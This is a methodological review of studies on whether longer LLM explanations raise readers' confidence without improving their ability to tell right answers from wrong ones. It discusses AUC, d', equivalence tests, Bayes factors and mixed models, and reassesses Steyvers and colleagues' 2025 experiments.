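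Some papers, such as *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), report the criterion as β instead of c, with a formula equivalent to raising e to the power c × d'. When d' is 0, β is always 1, the value meant to indicate no bias, even if people accept 90% of right and wrong answers alike. Studies of explanations often find discrimination close to chance, so c is the better choice for them.

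The measured criterion also depends on which decisions a study includes. Berger and colleagues analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, but calculated both rates only for cases in which a person disagreed with the AI. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of these cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. By the formulas above, those rates give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people mostly kept their own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants didn't answer before seeing the AI's choice, and 82% of their responses agreed with it. This difference doesn't mean that one group trusted the AI more, because people who have already committed to a different answer face a harder decision.

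Berger and colleagues also calculated d' and c for 16 conditions in which the AI explained itself, for example by highlighting words in a hotel review. Neither measure showed a clear overall pattern. Most of these explanations were not free-form prose, so the results are only indirect evidence about long texts.

### Persuasive explanations and wrong predictions

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, report a result that is hard to interpret without measuring the two separately. They asked 320 people to judge from a table of facts whether a student would pass a class, or whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o. A quarter got no explanation, and the rest got one that the model wrote in a neutral style, a persuasive style, or what the prompt called a "propaganda and logical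 fallacies style". Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw only predictions (p = .03). Persuasive explanations seemed to work less well, producing only a borderline increase. Accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions (p = .44), and Marusich and colleagues found no sign that explanations substantially affected calibration.

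An exploratory analysis then separated right predictions from wrong ones. Much of the extra reliance came from people following wrong predictions more often when they saw an explanation. This can explain why relying more on a mostly accurate AI did not make people more accurate. The AI was right roughly 70% of the time. If people follow right predictions 3 points more often and wrong ones 7 points more often, the gain and the loss are both 2.1 points, so accuracy does not change.

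Marusich and colleagues suggest that explanations reduced people's discernment. That may be correct, but a lower criterion could produce the same pattern. In the acceptance example above, reliance rises by 10 points for right answers and 16 for wrong ones, while d' barely changes. Marusich and colleagues show the split between right and wrong predictions only in a chart, and they don't report a significance test, d' or c. Each participant also saw only about six wrong predictions, too few to estimate any one person's discrimination well.

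Their measure of calibration doesn't fill this gap. It is the slope between people's confidence in their own choice, rated from 1 to 7, and their accuracy. A steep slope means people were right more often when they felt surer, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration as defined here. The scale can't show overconfidence, because a rating of 5 out of 7 isn't a probability.

The data are public, however, and each task had only two possible answers, so a researcher could combine people's decisions and confidence ratings into one scale. It would run from rejecting the AI's prediction with a confidence of 7 (sure the AI is wrong) to accepting it with a confidence of 7 (sure the AI is right). AUC on that scale would show whether explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones or only made them more willing to agree.

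Even that analysis could not show that length caused the effect, because the three kinds of explanation had similar word counts. Comparing them with the group that saw no explanation doesn't isolate length either, since that group lacked both the words and the supporting content.

### What the measures allow a researcher to conclude

If a study finds that long explanations raise confidence while AUC stays flat, the added text did not help these readers tell right answers from wrong ones. It may still have contained information that an expert could have used.

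If longer explanations make readers equally more confident in an AI's right and wrong answers, the readers may be responding to either length or content. One reader might never follow the arguments and add ten points whenever an explanation looks long. Another might read every sentence and add ten points because the long version gives two more plausible reasons. If the AI produces plausible reasons just as easily for its wrong answers, both readers become ten points more confident in every answer. Their ratings are identical, so no calculation based on those ratings can reveal which reader responded to length.

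Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers could tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of certainty. They suggested that readers processed the explanations shallowly and relied on cues such as length, but the content supporting the answers could explain the results equally well.

A padded explanation with the same claims would distinguish the two imaginary readers, because the first would still add ten points and the second would add none. What researchers can infer therefore depends on the study's design as well as its measures. In the table below, "flat" means that the data rule out any change large enough to matter, which a non-significant test alone does not show. The row with falling AUC or d' also assumes that the researchers have ruled out ceilings and ties as the cause.

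| Confidence or acceptance | AUC or d' | If the longer text makes new claims | If both texts make the same claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | The added text wasn't diagnostic for these readers. Words, supporting content or both persuaded them. | The extra words persuaded readers, through length itself or something that came with it, such as repetition. |
| Up | Up | Readers probably used diagnostic content. Words or supporting content may have persuaded them too. | The extra words made diagnostic content easier to use, and may also have persuaded readers directly. |
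| Up | Down | The added text was more persuasive for wrong answers, or obscured signs of error. | Padding obscured diagnostic content or helped wrong answers more. |
| Flat | Up | Readers probably used diagnostic content to raise some ratings and lower others. | The extra words made diagnostic content easier to use. |
| Flat | Flat | The longer text had no overall effect, though effects of words and content may have cancelled out. | The extra words had no overall effect, though some readers may have reacted in opposite ways. |

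## Showing that discrimination did not change

Small studies often miss real differences, so failing to find a change in how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones does not show that there was none. Suppose padding raises readers' confidence by ten points while their average AUC falls from 0.57 to 0.55, and the study detects only the change in confidence. That result would not be enough to conclude that length is a mere cue, meaning that it changes how much readers believe without changing how well they discriminate.

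### Two ways to support a claim of no change

The usual significance test can't support a claim of no change. A p-value above .05 means only that a difference this large would not be surprising if the true change were zero, and it might not be surprising if the true change were large either. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, describes repeated runs of a simulated experiment on a real effect, each with a 50% chance of reaching significance. One run gave p = .028 and the next gave p = .817.

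The 0.02 drop in AUC shows the same problem. With 60 readers, the standard error might be 0.030 and p would be .50. With 180 readers, the standard error might be 0.017 and p would be .24. The smaller study has the higher p-value, but it provides less information about whether discrimination changed.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed 15 effects from a project that repeated cancer experiments. The project had counted 11 of them as successful replications of "no effect" because neither the original nor the repeat was significant. Only four passed an equivalence test in both studies, even with a generous margin. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* found that only a fifth of non-significant results supported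 "no effect", while nearly two thirds were uninformative.

In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin, the smallest change that would matter, before they see the data. They then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside that margin. With a margin of 0.05 in either direction, the 180-reader study passes because its interval runs from −0.048 to 0.008. The 60-reader study fails because its interval runs from −0.069 to 0.029. Passing allows researchers to reject changes of 0.05 or more, with at most a 5% risk of passing when the true change is that large. It doesn't show that the change is zero. Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that a result can even be significantly different from zero and practically equivalent to it.

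The margin needs a justification. A change of 0.05 in AUC means ranking five more, or five fewer, of every 100 pairs correctly. Where theory offers no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has the resources to detect. That is risky here because it would give the 60-reader study a margin of nearly 0.09, and readers who start at an AUC of 0.57 could then lose all their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and still count as unchanged. The margin should be well below the difference between the readers' starting AUC and 0.5.

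A Bayes factor divides the probability of the data if discrimination did not change by their probability if it did. A result of 3 means the data are three times as likely under no change, which by convention counts as substantial evidence. Anything between 1/3 and 3 is weak evidence either way. Steyvers and colleagues report the inverse, as some papers do, so their Bayes factor of 0.23 for discrimination favors no change.

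To calculate it, researchers must say how large a change they would expect if there were one. This expectation is called the prior. The formula that Pawel and colleagues give for a bell-shaped prior centered on zero produces these results for the same drop of 0.02:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Bayes factor for no change, 60 readers | Bayes factor for no change, 180 readers |
|---|---|---|
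| 0.025 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.20 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

The Bayes factor depends far more on the prior than on the number of readers. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives a change of more than 0.20 a probability of about one third, which is hardly plausible for readers who start at 0.57. The Bayes factor of 6 mostly shows that no change that large occurred. In a replication reanalyzed in *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part II*, doubling the width of the prior likewise raised the Bayes factor for no effect from 7.73 to 15.04. The planned prior in *A preregistered multi-lab replication of Maier et al. (2014, Exp. 4)* was instead so narrow that strong evidence for no effect was hard to reach with a reasonable amount of data. Wider priors, added afterwards, gave Bayes factors above 30.

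Dienes suggests basing the prior on the effect of a stronger treatment. Imagining a golf swing is unlikely to improve it more than practicing does, so the gain from practice sets an upper limit. In a study of explanations, the gain from a condition that clearly helps readers spot errors could set the limit for improvements, and the distance to 0.5 could set the limit for losses.

The simulations in *re:Linde et al. (2021)* (2021) suggest that researchers can tune equivalence tests and Bayes factors to reach almost identical decisions, so the choice between them may not matter much. Pawel and colleagues recommend reporting both. For a claim about length as a cue, the equivalence test seems the better main test, because critics can debate a margin in AUC points more easily than the width of a prior.

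### How precisely a study can measure AUC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked out the standard error of an AUC for radiologists rating scans as normal or abnormal. With R right answers, W wrong ones and an AUC of A, it is:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (R × W)}

Q₁ is the probability that two random right answers both get higher confidence than a random wrong one, and Q₂ is the probability that one random right answer gets higher confidence than two random wrong ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as A ÷ (2 − A) and 2A² ÷ (1 + A). These formulas are derived from one shape of distribution, but other shapes gave similar standard errors.

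If A is 0.60, Q₁ is 0.429 and Q₂ is 0.450. For a reader who judges 20 right and 20 wrong answers:

SE = √{[0.24 + 19 × 0.069 + 19 × 0.090] ÷ 400} = √0.0081 = 0.09

The reader's 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.78, so 40 judgments are too few to show that the reader does better than chance. If the 40 questions are split across three lengths, the reader sees only six or seven right answers and as many wrong ones at each length, and the standard error rises to about 0.16.

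One person could never judge enough answers to fix this. By Hanley and McNeil's table, an 80% chance of telling an AUC of 0.70 from one of 0.75 takes 652 right and 652 wrong answers for each condition, even with a one-sided test. Studies therefore average over readers. The difference between one reader's AUCs at two lengths has a standard error of about 0.16 × √2, or 0.23, and averaging over N readers divides this by √N:

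| Readers | Standard error of the average difference | Difference detectable with 80% power | Narrowest margin with 80% power to show equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.030 | 0.083 | 0.087 |
| 180 | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| 500 | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.030 |

The third column assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the last assumes that the true change is exactly zero. A study with 60 readers could easily miss a fall from 0.57 to 0.50. With 180 readers, it would probably detect that fall but could miss one from 0.57 to 0.54.

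These figures are optimistic because they include only the noise from each reader's small number of answers. Real differences in how readers respond to length add little; a standard deviation of 0.05 in those responses would barely change the 0.23. Differences between questions can matter much more.

### Readers who cannot judge the answers

Even a precise result can be uninformative if the readers don't know enough to evaluate the answers. Their AUC will be near 0.5 with short explanations and can hardly fall further with long ones, which is a floor effect.

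Suppose a fifth of readers know physics, and padding lowers their AUC from 0.75 to 0.65, perhaps by hiding errors. The other readers are at 0.50 with or without padding. The overall average falls only from 0.55 to 0.53, and a large study would find this equivalent to no change. That conclusion would be correct on average but wrong for the readers who know physics.

Steyvers and colleagues' study shows that this risk is real. When participants rejected the AI's answer to a multiple-choice question and picked another, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions, so their own knowledge evidently added little.

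Screening participants for knowledge can help, but self-ratings are not enough. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, participants who rated their expertise in a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the others, with no good evidence of a real difference. A short test on the same subject, taken before the study and without the AI, is a better screen. If the test has ten questions with four options each, requiring at least six correct answers lets through only about 2% of people who guess.

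Researchers can also choose wrong answers whose errors readers can check from the text alone, such as an arithmetic mistake or a claim that contradicts the question. This raises AUC above chance without requiring experts, but the results then apply only to errors of that kind.

A further safeguard is to include a condition that ought to improve discrimination. If AUC doesn't rise in that condition, finding no change with length is only weak evidence that length doesn't affect discrimination. One candidate is wording that matches the model's confidence, so that the model says it is "not sure" when it has assigned its answer a low probability. Steyvers and colleagues found that AUC was higher with such wording. But readers can use these cues without understanding the subject, so an improvement would show only that they were paying attention and using the scale sensibly. Adding a sentence that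 points out the error in each wrong explanation would better test whether readers can use the content, provided the sentence doesn't simply say that the answer is wrong.

### Questions are a sample too

A study of 40 questions is meant to support conclusions about explanations in general. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* describes the materials as only a random sample of those the researchers could have used. More readers won't make up for too few questions, just as the narrow interval in the peer-review trial applied only to its ten reviews.

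Suppose padding adds ten points of confidence on a typical question, but its effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of eight points. A researcher wants to know whether it raises confidence equally for right and wrong answers. With 20 questions of each kind, the choice of questions alone gives that comparison a standard error of 8 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 2.5 points, however many readers take part. The study could not then reliably establish equality within a margin narrower than about seven points. With 100 questions of each kind, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. Each reader needn't judge all 200, because different readers can get different questions.

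A mixed model takes both kinds of sampling into account:

confidence = average + L × long + R × right + D × (long and right) + reader adjustments + question adjustments + noise

"Long" and "right" are 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. L is the effect of length on confidence in wrong answers, and R is the gap between right and wrong answers with short explanations. D is how much that gap changes when explanations are long, so it is the number to test for equivalence. Because D is in percentage points, a ceiling on the ratings can distort it. For yes-or-no decisions, a probit version of the model puts D on the scale of d', where it measures the change in discrimination.

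The adjustments are the random effects. The model treats them as draws from a wider population of readers and questions, estimates how much they vary, and widens the interval for D accordingly. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* distinguishes random intercepts, which let some readers be more trusting and some questions more convincing overall, from random slopes, which let an effect differ between readers or questions. A length study needs random slopes for length, because without them the model treats padding as equally effective on every question, and the interval will be too narrow if that is false.

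Small sets of questions may not support such a model. In *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals*, a study of word recognition with 24 items per translation direction, the estimates were unstable until the researchers dropped the random slopes. An older workaround is to run one analysis on readers' averages and another on questions' averages. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, this doesn't keep false positives at the intended rate.

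### Who sees which version

In a within-reader design, everyone sees both short and long explanations, though never for the same question. In a between-reader design, each person sees only one length. The within-reader design compares average confidence much more precisely, because a trusting person raises the averages for both lengths equally. If people's average confidence varies with a standard deviation of 12 points, that variation alone adds a standard error of about 2.2 points when comparing two separate groups of 60.

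For AUC, the advantage of the within-reader design nearly disappears. If 180 readers judge 40 answers each, split evenly across three lengths, the standard error of the difference between two lengths is 0.017. If 60 readers are assigned to each length instead, each reader's AUC is based on three times as many answers at that length. The standard error is then 0.016 if readers are equally able, and 0.019 if their true AUCs vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The between-reader design also prevents readers from comparing lengths, a comparison that might make a short explanation look thin. It seems the better choice when discrimination is the main question and there are plenty of readers.

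If one reader saw both versions of the same answer, the errors in the two AUCs would partly cancel, and *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) gives a correction for this. But this would also reveal the study's purpose to the reader, as it would in a padding trial.

Counterbalancing keeps differences between questions from distorting a within-reader comparison. With two lengths, half the readers see questions 1–20 with short explanations and 21–40 with long ones, and the other half see the reverse, so every question appears equally often at each length. Each block should have ten right answers and ten wrong ones, in random order. A between-reader design achieves the same balance by giving every group the same questions.

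Researchers should settle the following before collecting data:

- the smallest change in AUC or d' that matters, and why
- the prior for any Bayes factor, and the other priors they will report
- the number of readers and questions, based on a pilot study's estimates of how much both vary
- the knowledge test and its passing score
- the condition that should improve discrimination, and how much improvement it must show before a flat result counts
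- which readers see which questions at which length
- the statistical model, and what they will simplify first if it doesn't fit

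## A worked assessment: the 2025 question-answering experiments

Steyvers and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Later papers cite the study for stronger claims, including that readers treat length as a sign of expertise. The study is unusually informative because it measured readers' ability to judge answers as well as their confidence, but it did not hold content fixed.

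### What the participants saw

Three models produced the explanations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test set that ranges from high-school to professional level. The third model gave short answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. Steyvers and colleagues call it GPT-4o, but in their methods section they identify it as gpt-4o-mini, a smaller version.

The researchers first measured model confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they read off the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". They then picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence fairly evenly.

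The 301 participants were native English speakers living in the United States. Each saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the AI's answer to each one was correct. In the multiple-choice experiments, they then chose an answer themselves.

In Experiment 1, 122 people saw default explanations, which a model writes when the prompt only asks it to explain its answer. The other 179 people, in Experiment 2, saw explanations that varied in stated certainty and length. Each explanation described the model as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer. Each was also long, short or "uncertainty-only", meaning it gave no reasons, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The three levels of certainty and three lengths made nine styles.

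The prompt for long explanations included nothing about length, while the prompt for short ones included the phrase "a very short explanation" and the instruction "Use as few words as possible."

| Model | Questions | Answers correct | Median words: long | Short | Uncertainty-only | People in Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 350 multiple-choice | 55% | 115 | 34 | 9 | 60 |
| PaLM2 | 350 multiple-choice | 50% | 64 | 24 | 9 | 60 |
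| GPT-4o mini | 336 trivia | 63% | 95 | 24 | 9 | 59 |

Using hundreds of questions is a strength, because a few odd explanations can't produce the result. But each question received few ratings. Sixty people judging 40 questions each give 2,400 ratings, or about seven per question, which is less than one for each of the nine styles. The averages are still meaningful, but the ratings can't show which individual explanations persuaded people.

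### Default explanations and stated certainty

Experiment 1 compared the models' internal probabilities with the confidence of people who read the default explanations:

| Model | ECE, model confidence | ECE, human confidence | AUC, model confidence | AUC, human confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

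The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the readers did. On the multiple-choice questions, the readers' calibration error came mainly from overconfidence. On trivia, their calibration was almost as good as the model's, but they separated right answers from wrong ones just as poorly as on the other questions.

In Experiment 2, the model's stated certainty strongly affected people's confidence, which was higher for "somewhat sure" than for "not sure" and highest for "sure". The Bayes factor exceeded 100 for each step and each model.

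Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched model confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two matched, such as ratings of "not sure" explanations for answers the model had assigned a low probability. Human AUC in these ratings was 0.694 for GPT-3.5, 0.652 for PaLM2 and 0.689 for GPT-4o mini, and ECE was lower than with default explanations.

These gains are somewhat inflated because Steyvers and colleagues chose the boundaries between low, medium and high model confidence that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure the gains. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC over all the boundaries they tried was 0.649, still above 0.589. The matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, since most participants didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted.

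### How strong the length results are

Long explanations produced higher confidence than short ones (Bayes factor 25), and short explanations produced higher confidence than uncertainty-only statements (Bayes factor above 100). Average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for uncertainty-only statements (Bayes factor 0.23). These results combine data from all three models.

The text doesn't give the size of the length effects in percentage points, but a chart shows the average confidence for each style. The Bayes factors allow a rough estimate. If they come from paired comparisons of all 179 people and use the usual default prior, a Bayes factor of 25 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 3.5. The average gain from short to long would then be about a quarter of the standard deviation of people's individual gains.

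Each person gave about 13 ratings at each length. If those ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gain would be around three percentage points. Replacing a short explanation with a long one therefore probably has a real but small effect.

The same method casts doubt on the claim that discrimination stayed the same. The Bayes factor of 0.23 favors no change, but it implies a standard error of about 0.021 for the drop of 0.03. This gives a 90% interval from roughly −0.065 to 0.005, which would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05. Because the published averages are rounded, the lower limit could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.09. Long explanations could therefore have removed nearly all of the small ability to discriminate that people showed with bare statements.

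The Bayes factor looks more reassuring than the interval because the default prior is too wide. The prior's width depends on how much the AUC difference varies between people, which is a lot when each person judges so few answers. Here the prior gives a 50% probability to an AUC change of more than 0.20. With a bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 0.05, the Bayes factor for no change would be about 1.1, so the data would hardly favor either hypothesis.

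### Why the AUC comparison may hide a difference

Stated certainty makes the AUC comparison harder to interpret. Every question appeared with all three levels of certainty, so the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right. The wording still changed people's ratings, which added noise to any AUC calculated across the three levels.

For example, suppose a reader rates right answers 70% and wrong ones 60%, but takes off 20 points whenever the model's response includes "not sure". Right answers then get 70% or 50%, and wrong ones get 60% or 40%. The right answer has the higher rating in only three of the four possible pairs, so AUC falls from 1 to 0.75, although the reader knows as much as before.

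Steyvers and colleagues don't mention calculating AUC separately for each level of certainty, and four or five ratings per person in each style would hardly have been enough to do so. If the wording affected people more when they had nothing else to judge by, it would have lowered AUC most for the uncertainty-only statements. The true drop from uncertainty-only to long would then be larger than 0.03.

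Ties could have a similar effect if the code follows the printed formula, which gives them no credit. Participants are likely to give nearly identical statements the same rating, so ties would probably lower AUC more for uncertainty-only statements than for long explanations. The floor effect from participants' limited knowledge could also hide a drop.

The paper and its supplement also give no AUC for short explanations, so readers can't tell from the published results whether going from a short explanation to a long one changed discrimination. Most people have that comparison in mind when they talk about longer explanations.

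### What changed along with length

The model wrote the long and short explanations separately, so the two versions often made different claims, as the cart explanations did. The "not sure" prompts required the model to explain why it was not sure of its answer, so those explanations also contained reasons for doubt, which the long and short versions could treat differently.

In the cart question, for example, the long "not sure" explanation first suggests that the carts might move in different directions, then points out that carts that stick together move together, and concludes that velocity is most likely the right answer. The short one never returns to velocity and ends by naming linear momentum as correct. (The table in the main text omits that last sentence without marking the cut, but the supplement includes it.) A reader who trusts the answer less after reading the short version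 may be responding sensibly to its content.

The first version of the study, *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), includes explanations for a chemistry question about which of four compounds has an incorrect name. GPT-3.5 wrongly picked "iron(III) nitrate". The reason given in its short "not sure" explanation is that iron(III) nitrate is the correct name, which is a reason to reject that answer.

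The long "sure" explanation of the same answer contains a mistake that readers could catch without knowing any chemistry. It argues that the name should be iron(III) nitrate, not iron(II) nitrate, but the option already says iron(III). Some explanations therefore contained usable diagnostic content, but two questions are too few to show how common it was, or how often short explanations undermined their own answers.

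That first version also reports a separate test of length, with 40 people per model and no uncertainty-only condition. For GPT-3.5, the Bayes factor for a length effect was below 1 at every level of certainty. For PaLM2, long explanations raised confidence only when the model was "not sure", where the Bayes factor exceeded 100.

If readers trusted longer texts more because of their length, the effect should also appear when the model is "sure". An effect limited to "not sure" explanations is better explained by a difference in content, such as long texts returning to arguments for the answer. But this test was too small to rule out a general effect of a few points. If ratings again varied by 25 points, each comparison had a standard error of about two points.

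The larger study's strongest result, the difference between short explanations and uncertainty-only statements, is also the hardest to attribute to length. The median short explanation was only 15 to 25 words longer than the median uncertainty-only statement, while the median long explanation was 40 to 81 words longer than the median short one. Yet the evidence for the first difference was stronger. Because both comparisons used the same participants and the same test, this means the first effect was larger relative to the noise.

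One possibility is that people respond to proportional increases in length, since each step made the text roughly three or four times as long. A simpler one is that people find an answer more believable when it comes with a reason. A placebic explanation as long as the short ones would have helped distinguish between these possibilities. Every participant also saw all three lengths, so the bare statements may have looked especially thin next to full explanations.

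### What the open data could settle

Steyvers and colleagues have made their data and code public. A reanalysis could compare AUC for long and short explanations, show whether one model or one level of certainty produced most of the length effect, and check how the code treats ties. Someone could also read the short explanations and count how many contradict the answer they are supposed to explain. If the length effect persisted after excluding the questions with contradictory explanations, contradictions would not be its main cause.

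The experiments lacked a condition in which a longer text contains the same claims as the short one, and no reanalysis can supply it. The supplement describes a technique that could have produced such a text. In Experiment 3, Steyvers and colleagues asked the models to rewrite their default explanations to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Several of the rewritten cart explanations are almost identical apart from the stated certainty. The researchers could have used a similar prompt to request a longer or shorter version of one explanation with the same claims, then checked that the claims matched.

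### What the study supports

The study gives good evidence that adding a short explanation to a bare answer makes people more confident in it, and reasonable evidence that a naturally longer explanation adds a little more confidence. It gives no sign that the longer texts made these readers better at spotting wrong answers. These findings can help a company decide how much its assistant should write for non-experts.

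The study doesn't show that extra words without extra claims would have had the same effect, or that the long explanations contained nothing a more knowledgeable reader could have used.

Steyvers and colleagues' suggestion of shallow processing is plausible. Participants were judging difficult questions outside their expertise, often could not check the argument, and responded strongly to the stated certainty, which was an obvious cue. Steyvers and colleagues also cite older persuasion research and the peer-review trial. The trial is better evidence for an effect of length because it was designed to limit the new content.

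The same data are also consistent with readers paying attention but being unable to check what they read. Response times offer a little evidence that people react to more than length. Marusich and colleagues used three kinds of explanation with similar word counts, and people took much longer to respond to the most extreme persuasive style. The timer started only after the whole explanation had appeared, so display time can't explain the delay. The content or tone apparently slowed people down, although this study used a different task and different explanations.

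### How the result changed in retelling

Even the abstract is imprecise about the length result. According to it, longer explanations increased confidence "even when the extra length did not improve answer accuracy". The extra length could not have improved accuracy, because the model chose its answer before it wrote the explanation. The relevant finding is that longer explanations did not help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

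Steyvers and colleagues changed the prompts and then selected the ratings for which the wording matched the model's confidence. They did not train any models, although the university's announcement (UC Irvine, 2025) reports that language models "can be trained to provide explanations" that help people gauge uncertainty.

In their later review, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) write that users tend to interpret longer responses as more confident. Participants in the experiments had estimated whether the answer was correct, which is a different judgment because a reader can think a model sounds very confident and still expect it to be wrong. The review also reasonably suggests that non-experts may be especially susceptible to length, but the published comparison of participants with high and low self-rated expertise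 concerned calibration and discrimination, not the effect of length.

Koch (2026) goes further in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of how AI affects people's judgments of their own ability. He concludes from the study that "verbosity functions as a proxy for expertise", and that long, fluent explanations trigger a mental shortcut in which readers skip checking their comprehension. He adds that readers may also overestimate their own understanding.

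The experiments measured none of the steps in this account. Participants did not rate the AI's expertise or the fluency of its explanations, and nobody tested whether they had understood what they read. They estimated their knowledge of each topic only once, at the end, after seeing texts of every length, so those estimates can't show how longer explanations affected their sense of understanding. Koch mentions 301 participants, but only the 179 in Experiment 2 saw explanations of different lengths.

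Koch also cites the study when he recommends that AI systems express their confidence in "calibrated, quantitative terms rather than fluent prose". The study tested phrases such as "somewhat sure", not numerical confidence, so it is evidence that matching ordinary language to model confidence can help.

His account could still be right. The study makes it a more interesting hypothesis, and testing it would require ratings of expertise, a measure of understanding, and explanations with matched content.

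### Newer experiments and older models

The models are now several generations old. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5 between August and October 2023 and PaLM2 in January 2024. Newer models may contradict themselves less often and give more convincing arguments for wrong answers. The effect of length on human readers could persist, but the results about diagnostic content are less likely to carry over to newer models, because those results depend on what each model writes.

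A limited search of recent preprints found no direct replication with newer models, though one may exist. The closest experiment, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, suggests that length can affect discrimination after all. Response length made only a modest difference when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people were much more likely to answer correctly after a medium-length response than after a short or long one, which more often led them to choose the AI's wrong answer.

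If discrimination is best at intermediate lengths, comparing only the longest and shortest texts could miss the change. Steyvers and colleagues reported AUC for only those two, which is another reason to calculate it for their short explanations, the intermediate length. However, the two studies' length categories may not correspond. Participants in the newer study also often trusted the step-by-step reasoning even when its conclusion was wrong, so the structure of the text may matter as well as its length.

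*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar comparison between a bare answer and an explanation. People saw an AI's answer first and then its explanation. Their accuracy hardly changed (49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after), but they became more confident (p = .010). The reported test statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people. Everyone saw the explanation last, so extra time to think could also have raised their confidence.

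Repeating Experiment 2 with a current model would be fairly cheap. Steyvers and colleagues paid participants $8 each in the multiple-choice experiments and $5 in the trivia one, a total of $1,255 for the 179 people. A replication would need more people to measure AUC precisely. It should also replace or supplement the uncertainty-only statements with padded versions of the short explanations.

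## When length and content varied together: what statistics can recover

Most studies of AI explanations let length and content vary together, as Steyvers and colleagues did. Their results can still be informative, and statistical adjustment can sometimes partly separate the effects of length and content. But adjustment only works if some of the texts are long and say little, or are short and say a lot.

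### Three studies of human readers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI, which was right half the time. Some responses had an explanation, links to sources, or both. The researchers made the short responses by deleting the explanation from the long ones. In their published example, this cut the response from 93 words to 12 and removed the two population figures that settle the question.

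| Responses without links | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| People agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| d' | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| c | −0.61 | −0.86 |

The values of d' (discrimination) and c (the response criterion) were calculated from the percentages above them; Kim and colleagues do not report them. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. The rise of 0.17 in d' has a standard error of about 0.16, so discrimination may not have changed. Both d' values are negative because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, and the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones.

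Kim and colleagues also report a highly significant interaction, in which explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With only two possible answers, a general rise in agreement with the AI is enough to produce this interaction.

One result in the study suggests that content mattered. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer "yes" but then listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it wasn't. Without any explanation the figure was 73.2%, averaged over responses with and without links. So at least some people read the explanations and used what they found. But the contradictions were accidental, and the three questions where they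 occurred may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

In interviews before the experiment, one person said that the more explanation ChatGPT could provide, the more they would be able to rely on the answer. They could have meant more words or more reasons, and the experiment can't separate their effects either.

*Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2025) compared explanations of several lengths. People in Japan chose a route with the help of an AI's recommendation. In the first experiment, explanations increased trust and acceptance compared with no explanation, but 300 characters did no better than 100. The second experiment added lengths of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted more recommendations with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ significantly among 100, 300 and 1,000. Length did not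 affect their trust ratings.

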